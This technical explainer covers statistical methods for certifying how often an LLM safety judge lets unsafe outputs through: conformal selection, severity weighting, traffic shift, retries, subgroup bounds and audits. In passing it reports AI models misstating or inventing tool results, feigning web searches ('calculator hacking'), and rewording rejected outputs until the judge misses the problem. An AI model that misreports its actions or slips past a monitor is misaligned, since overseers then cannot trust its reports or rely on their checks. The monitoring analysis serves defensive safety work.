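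Feng and colleagues derive a large-sample condition for when machine labels help. In this example, the labeller's false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.045%, less than half the unsafe share. The condition is much easier to meet when failures are common. At a failure rate of 15% and a target of 25%, the labeller with f = 1% would help.

The method was tested on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and on Alpaca-7B's answers to prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The rate of false certifications stayed within the 5% limit. The method beat using human labels alone only when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference, which uses machine labels to reduce the variance of an estimate based on human labels, usually had more power than the method.

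Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid in finite samples, but their theorem limits false certification to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, including n₁. If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 human-labeled outputs contains about one unsafe output, so the remainder could be large. Feng and colleagues say that their approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and that Clopper–Pearson limits might help. They also assume the human labels are correct, which they note is doubtful for safety judgments.

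### Counting severity instead of errors

A yes-or-no label gives a rude answer the same weight as working instructions for a weapon. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, let the operator give each output a severity L between 0 and 1. Their framework, SCoRE, can bound either of two averages:

- The marginal deployment risk is the expected severity released per output judged. With yes-or-no labels, it is the number of unsafe approvals per output judged.
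- The selective deployment risk is the expected average severity among approvals. With yes-or-no labels, it is the FDR.

Both bounds use e-values, adapted so that the expected value of severity times e-value is at most 1. For the marginal risk, the operator approves an output if its e-value is at least 1/α. The severity released is then never more than α times severity times e-value, so its expected value is at most α. In practice she doesn't need to calculate e-values. The rule is equivalent to approving a new output if

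(1 + total severity of calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The method for the selective risk calculates a different e-value for each output and applies the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Both guarantees hold for any judge if the calibration and new outputs are exchangeable. They also hold exactly if the sampling weights are known and depend only on what is visible before labelling. Estimated weights give only large-sample guarantees.

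Suppose 20 of 1,999 calibration outputs score above a cut-off and break the policy, but all 20 are merely rude and have a severity of 0.01. The rule for marginal risk gives 1.2/2,000, or 0.06%. With yes-or-no labels, it would give 21/2,000, or 1.05%. Severity weighting keeps trivial violations from dominating the calculation. It also keeps mistaken labels from dominating if reviewers' false alarms are mostly for minor violations.

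The choice between the two averages depends on who bears the risk. Suppose one judge approves 9,000 of 10,000 outputs and another approves 90, and each approves nine outputs of severity 1 and the rest of severity 0. The marginal risk is 0.09% for both, but the selective risk is 0.1% for the first judge and 10% for the second. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal risk when there is a fixed budget for total harm, because keeping it at or below α limits the expected total severity to α times the number of outputs judged. They recommend the selective risk when only low-risk cases should be released, as with reports that doctors rely on.

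Both averages still have difficulties with rare harms. The 1 in the numerator allows for the new output having the highest severity, so a marginal target of 0.1% still requires at least 999 calibration outputs. Severity weighting can also make a target trivial to meet without the operator noticing. If 1% of outputs are unsafe and their average severity is 0.05, releasing everything gives a marginal and a selective risk of 0.05%, which already meets a target of 0.1%. She has to compare α with the average severity of unfiltered outputs, just as she compared it with π. Because both guarantees concern averages, one output of severity 1 counts the same as a hundred of severity 0.01.

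Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on the chest X-ray reports used in earlier work on conformal selection, and based severity on a weighted count of wrong findings. They calibrated on 100 reports and tested on 200, and both risks stayed close to their targets on average over 100 runs. With 100 calibration reports, the marginal rule can't approve anything at a target below about 1% of the maximum severity, so the experiment gives no evidence about rarer harms.

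## Does the bound survive new traffic, retries and subgroups?

The judge from the earlier table has a miss rate of 5% and a safe pass rate of 90%. When the base rate is 1%, the unsafe share φ of the outputs it approves is 0.06%. If the base rate rises to 20% after an operator has certified the judge, the odds formula gives a share of 1.4%. A certificate for the miss rate would still hold, but a certificate that φ is at most 0.1% would have failed as soon as the base rate passed 1.8%.

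New kinds of unsafe output are harder to deal with, because they change the miss rate as well. Suppose the base rate stays at 1%, but half of the unsafe outputs are now of a kind that was not in the calibration set, and the judge approves 80% of these. The miss rate rises to 42.5% and φ to 0.47%, so neither certificate holds. The operator would see little sign of this in her logs, because the judge's approval rate rises by less than half a percentage point. When the base rate rises to 20%, by contrast, the approval rate drops from 89% to 73%, which she would notice.

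Replacing the model that writes the outputs can also change the miss rate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared how often wrong programs by 17 models pass the original tests of the programming benchmark HumanEval. The rate rose almost in step with the model's skill, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The tests were the same for every model, but stronger models make subtler mistakes.

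For judges that return a score, a new threshold may be enough. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on wrong answers to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them let through more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from the 8-billion-parameter version. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Resetting the threshold requires labelled outputs from the new model.

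### Correcting for a change in traffic

If only the base rate has changed, the operator can put the new π into the formula and keep her old β and s. Reweighting the calibration set has the same effect: when π goes from 1% to 20%, each unsafe calibration output counts 20 times as much as before and each safe one about 0.8 times. She can even estimate the new π without labels, by solving the earlier formula for the approval rate, a = πβ + (1 − π)s:

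π = (s − a)/(s − β).

An approval rate of 73% gives (0.90 − 0.73)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 20%, which is the correct base rate. But the formula works only if β and s stay the same. With the new kind of unsafe output, it gives a base rate of 0.56% and an unsafe share of 0.03%, when the true unsafe share is 0.47%.

Weighted conformal p-values handle a different change, a shift in the mix of visible features. Suppose medical questions made up 10% of traffic when the operator collected her labels and now make up 40%. Each medical output in the calibration set gets a weight of 40/10, or 4, and every other output gets 60/90, or 0.67. If 5% of medical answers and 0.5% of other answers are unsafe, the base rate has risen from 0.95% to 2.3%, and the weights account for this without any new labels.

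Reweighting the calibration data keeps the bound valid for new traffic only under an assumption called covariate shift. The mix of features may change, but outputs with the same features must be as likely to be unsafe as before. If a model update doubled the rate of unsafe medical answers, the weights would not change to reflect it. A topic that never occurred in the calibration data has no finite weight, so the method cannot cover it.

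| Correction | What the operator must know | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Put a new π into the formula | the new base rate | the miss rate and the safe pass rate |
| Weighted conformal p-values | how much more or less common each kind of output has become | the chance that an output with given features is unsafe |

Weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg step relies on. With equal weights, a calibration set that happens to give one new output a small p-value tends to give the others small ones too. With unequal weights, one p-value can be small because the calibration weights happen to be low, which may make other p-values larger. Weighted conformalized selection, the replacement in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, finds a separate limit for each new output j:

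1. Treat j as a member of the calibration set and recalculate the p-values of the other new outputs.
2. Set j's own p-value to zero, run Benjamini–Hochberg, and call the number of approvals Rⱼ.
3. Approve j provisionally if its original p-value is at most αRⱼ/m, where m is the size of the batch.
4. Prune the provisional list, because Rⱼ can differ from one output to another. The simplest version keeps only outputs whose Rⱼ is no larger than the number kept.

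The simplest pruning usually approves too few outputs, and two randomised versions approve more. In practice the ordinary step may be good enough. Jin and Candès prove that it controls the FDR as the calibration set grows, provided the weights are bounded. It also controlled the FDR in all their experiments.

Errors in the weights are a bigger worry. If γ is the largest factor by which any estimated weight is wrong, the guarantee for a large batch weakens from α to about αγ². Weights that are wrong by a factor of two for some kind of output turn a 5% bound into a 20% one. This is a worst case, and the actual FDR may be much lower. But the drug discovery experiments give little evidence about the effect of such errors, because Jin and Candès chose the calibration molecules themselves, favoring those their model expected to be active, and so knew the weights exactly. An operator who estimates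 weights from a topic classifier doesn't know them exactly.

### How far misbehaviour rates move

OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence about changes in the base rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the final reply in each conversation. The table gives disallowed replies per 100,000. Its last row adds up all nine categories of disallowed content that the study compares across the four models, assuming no reply falls into more than one.

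| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| All nine categories | 195 | 233 | 225 | 274 |

These are the base rates for a judge placed after the model. The total is fairly steady at 0.2% to 0.3%, but individual categories change a lot, some in opposite directions. Extremism rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, although from so few cases that the factor is uncertain. Misalignment, which the table leaves out, also changed. Replies that misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, so a judge with fixed error rates would have approved outputs with this fault about three times as often. A certificate for all harms together should therefore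 stay valid longer than a certificate for one of them.

The rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the median category, they varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The change of model mattered more only for the categories that varied most. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other changes during these periods, and for the rarest categories some of the weekly variation must be chance. Even so, an operator can't assume that a certificate will hold until the model is replaced.

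Their main proposal is to forecast the new base rates before a release. They take conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and label the results. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. On average over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better than assuming no change.

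The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked mattered less. The data exclude business customers, API developers and conversations with attached files, where traffic may have changed differently.

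An operator who expects changes of this size can leave a margin. To keep φ below 1% even if a low base rate triples, she has to certify a bound of about 0.33% today. That takes about 900 labelled approvals with no unsafe ones, instead of 299. The margin doesn't cover new kinds of harm that the judge is worse at catching.

### Resampling until the judge approves

Many systems ask the model to try again after a rejection. Retrying can raise the unsafe share of approved outputs even when the traffic, model and judge stay the same, because the model answers some prompts safely less often than others.

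Suppose that 0.1% of the model's outputs are unsafe for 99% of prompts, and 95% are unsafe for the other 1%. The judge has β = 5% and s = 95%. If the system makes one attempt per prompt, the average base rate is about 1.05% and the unsafe share of approvals is 0.06%. The difficult prompts do little harm here because the judge rejects 90.5% of their outputs, so they account for only 0.1% of approvals.

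If the system retries until the judge approves, every prompt ends in a delivered output. The usual formula, applied with each prompt's own π, then gives an unsafe share of 0.005% for easy prompts and 50% for difficult ones. Difficult prompts now make up 1% of deliveries, so the overall unsafe share is about 0.5%. That is nine times the share with one attempt, although the miss rate is 5% in both systems.

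| Attempts allowed | Prompts answered | Unsafe share of all delivered outputs | Unsafe share of those approved on the last attempt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 0.10% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.14% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.32% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 0.51% | – |

Most of the benefit of retrying comes from the second attempt. By the third, the prompts still unanswered are mostly the difficult ones, and 12% of the outputs approved on that attempt are unsafe. An operator in this position could allow one retry and then refuse. She should also calibrate on the outputs the whole system delivers, since labels from single attempts come from a different population.

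Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied resampling with 37 models on nine benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They argue that with unlimited attempts, the share of correct answers converges to the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct (1 − φ). They call this precision minus the model's unaided accuracy the "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 solver-judge pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gain correlated with the measured gain, more strongly at ten attempts than at three.

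The limit is right for a single prompt. For a mixture of prompts, it fails if the precision comes from pooled single attempts. In the example above, the pooled precision is 99.94%, but only 99.5% of delivered outputs are safe. Iyengar avoids this by applying the formula to each task and averaging afterwards. With N attempts, the chance that a task ends in a correct answer is

(1 − φ) × (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ),

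where φ and a are the unsafe share and the approval rate for that task alone, and "unsafe" means wrong. The first factor is the ceiling on the quality of accepted answers, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the system kept the last attempt if the judge had rejected all ten. That is reasonable on a benchmark, where a rejected answer may still earn a point. In the safety example, the judge would reject all ten attempts for 37% of difficult prompts, and nearly all of the outputs released for those prompts would be unsafe. This would raise the unsafe share from 0.32% to about 0.7%.

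### Attempts and judges that fail together

These formulas assume that the attempts at a prompt are independent. If the system shows the model why the judge objected, each attempt builds on the last and the assumption fails. The model may fix the problem, or it may reword the output until the judge no longer recognises the problem, and the operator can't tell from the formulas which has happened.

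The formulas also need a miss rate that applies to the model in use. Aksu states that the odds law requires the judge's errors to be independent of the model's, given whether the answer is correct. Lu and colleagues found that this condition often fails. Compared with weaker models, those that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Gains from judging were smallest when a model judged its own answers. An operator whose judge comes from the same family as her model should therefore measure β on that model's outputs.

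Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help. On the MATH-500 problems, Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ratio β/s rose from 0.545 to 0.559, so an acceptance became slightly weaker evidence. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. In general, extra votes lower the ceiling on quality when they increase β by a larger factor than s.

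Error rates also vary from task to task. Iyengar used the judges' average error rates to forecast the benefit of nine calls on GPQA. At 64 attempts, the forecast gain was 10 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. A forecast that used each task's own error rates gave 4.6. All of these figures concern correct and incorrect answers, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for unsafe outputs.

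### Small groups inside a good average

A bound on all approvals can hide a dangerous group. Suppose 50 of 10,000 approved outputs are unsafe, a share of 0.5%. If 200 of the approvals are answers about chemistry and 40 of these are unsafe, the unsafe share for chemistry is 20%, while for everything else it is 0.1%. The overall figure limits the share in a group only through the group's size:

unsafe share in the group ≤ overall unsafe share / group's fraction of approvals.

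For chemistry this gives 0.5%/2%, or 25%, which is little comfort. The smaller the group, the weaker the limit.

The direct remedy is to run a separate selection for each group. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* does this in medicine with StratCP. A model proposes a diagnosis from retinal images or slides of tumour tissue, and StratCP selects the patients for whom doctors can act on it. For each possible diagnosis, StratCP computes conformal p-values from expert-labelled cases and controls the FDR among the patients who receive that diagnosis. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, cites earlier work by Jin and Candès for the theory of this step.

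One test predicted whether a brain tumour carries a mutation in the IDH genes, with a 5% limit on errors. StratCP was wrong about 4.6% of the patients it selected as having the mutation. Standard conformal prediction, which averages over all patients, was wrong in 9.6% of the cases it selected. In a test with 39 possible eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, and StratCP selected about 119 patients while standard conformal prediction selected 98. *Act or Defer* reports that a version for health records had its largest gains on rarer and higher-stakes classes.

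The patients StratCP does not select are harder cases than average, so it calibrates their lists of possible diagnoses only on past patients it would also have left unselected. The same caution applies to outputs that a safety judge passes to human reviewers, because error rates measured on all traffic don't describe them.

A safety operator would more likely group outputs by topic, language or type of user. She has to define the groups before she sees the labels, for the same reason she has to fix a list of thresholds in advance. She must also be able to assign each output to a group without knowing whether it is unsafe.

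Separate bounds for each topic require many more labels. Each 1% certificate takes 299 clean labels, so ten topics need 2,990. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each topic needs 528, or 5,280 in total. She should sample each topic separately, because chemistry makes up 2% of approvals and she would have to label about 15,000 random approvals to get 299 on chemistry.

When a subgroup has few labels, conformal selection must approve a minimum number of its outputs or none. If 20 of 1,000 calibration outputs concern chemistry, the smallest possible p-value for that subgroup is 1/21. At α = 5%, the procedure must then approve at least 95% of the chemistry outputs in a batch, or none. Merging chemistry with related topics would provide more labels, but the bound would then apply only to the merged group.

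An FDR guarantee for each topic doesn't guarantee the same FDR overall. Suppose each of ten topics is like the earlier extreme case, where all the traffic is unsafe and the selection approves one output in 5% of batches and nothing in the rest. The FDR is 5% in every topic. But if the topics are independent, the selection approves something in at least one topic in 40% of batches, and everything it approves is unsafe, so the operator's overall FDR is 40%. Certified thresholds don't have this problem, because the overall unsafe share is a weighted average of the topics' shares. If at most 1% of the outputs above the threshold are unsafe in every topic, at most 1% are unsafe overall.

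### Auditing what users receive

The most direct check is to have people review a random sample of the outputs that users received. The sample reflects the current base rate, any new kinds of unsafe output that the reviewers can recognise, and the effect of retries, so the operator doesn't have to estimate weights or assume that attempts are independent. If the reviewers find no unsafe outputs among 299 drawn at random from one week's approvals, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the outputs approved that week were unsafe.

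An audit is more likely to detect a larger problem. The table shows how often an audit of 299 approvals would find at least one unsafe output in this section's examples.

| Situation | Unsafe share of approvals | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 1%, one attempt | 0.06% | 15% |
| Base rate rises to 20% | 1.4% | 98% |
| Retries without limit | 0.5% | 78% |
| Unsafe chemistry answers | 0.5% overall | 78% |

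Even with the first system, at least one unsafe output appears in about one audit out of seven, so a single one is no reason for alarm, but three or four would be. The chemistry problem would be hard to identify from such an audit, because the sample would contain about six chemistry answers, one or two of them unsafe. An extra 30 answers drawn only from chemistry would almost certainly include an unsafe one. For the same reason, it makes sense to sample more heavily from outputs the judge approved on a late attempt. The operator must then calculate a limit for each group and weight it by the group's size.

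Weekly audits also raise the chance that at least one bound is false. If each weekly bound has a 5% chance of being false, two or three of the 52 bounds in a year could be. To be 95% confident that all 52 bounds hold, she needs 692 clean labels a week instead of 299. As before, reviewers' mistakes limit what any of these audits can certify.

Williams and colleagues ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. Assuming that the search would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds, they could be 95% confident that no new kind was more common than about 3 in 100,000. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

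An audit covers only past outputs, so the operator still has to decide how far to trust last week's result. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses part of this by attaching uncertainty ranges to rates over a finite window of cases, such as how often a predictor commits to an answer or defers, with tests on the toxicity and solubility of chemicals. The ranges allow for chance variation between windows. Kotte's impossibility result means that no audit of released outputs can guarantee next week's unsafe share if traffic can change arbitrarily.
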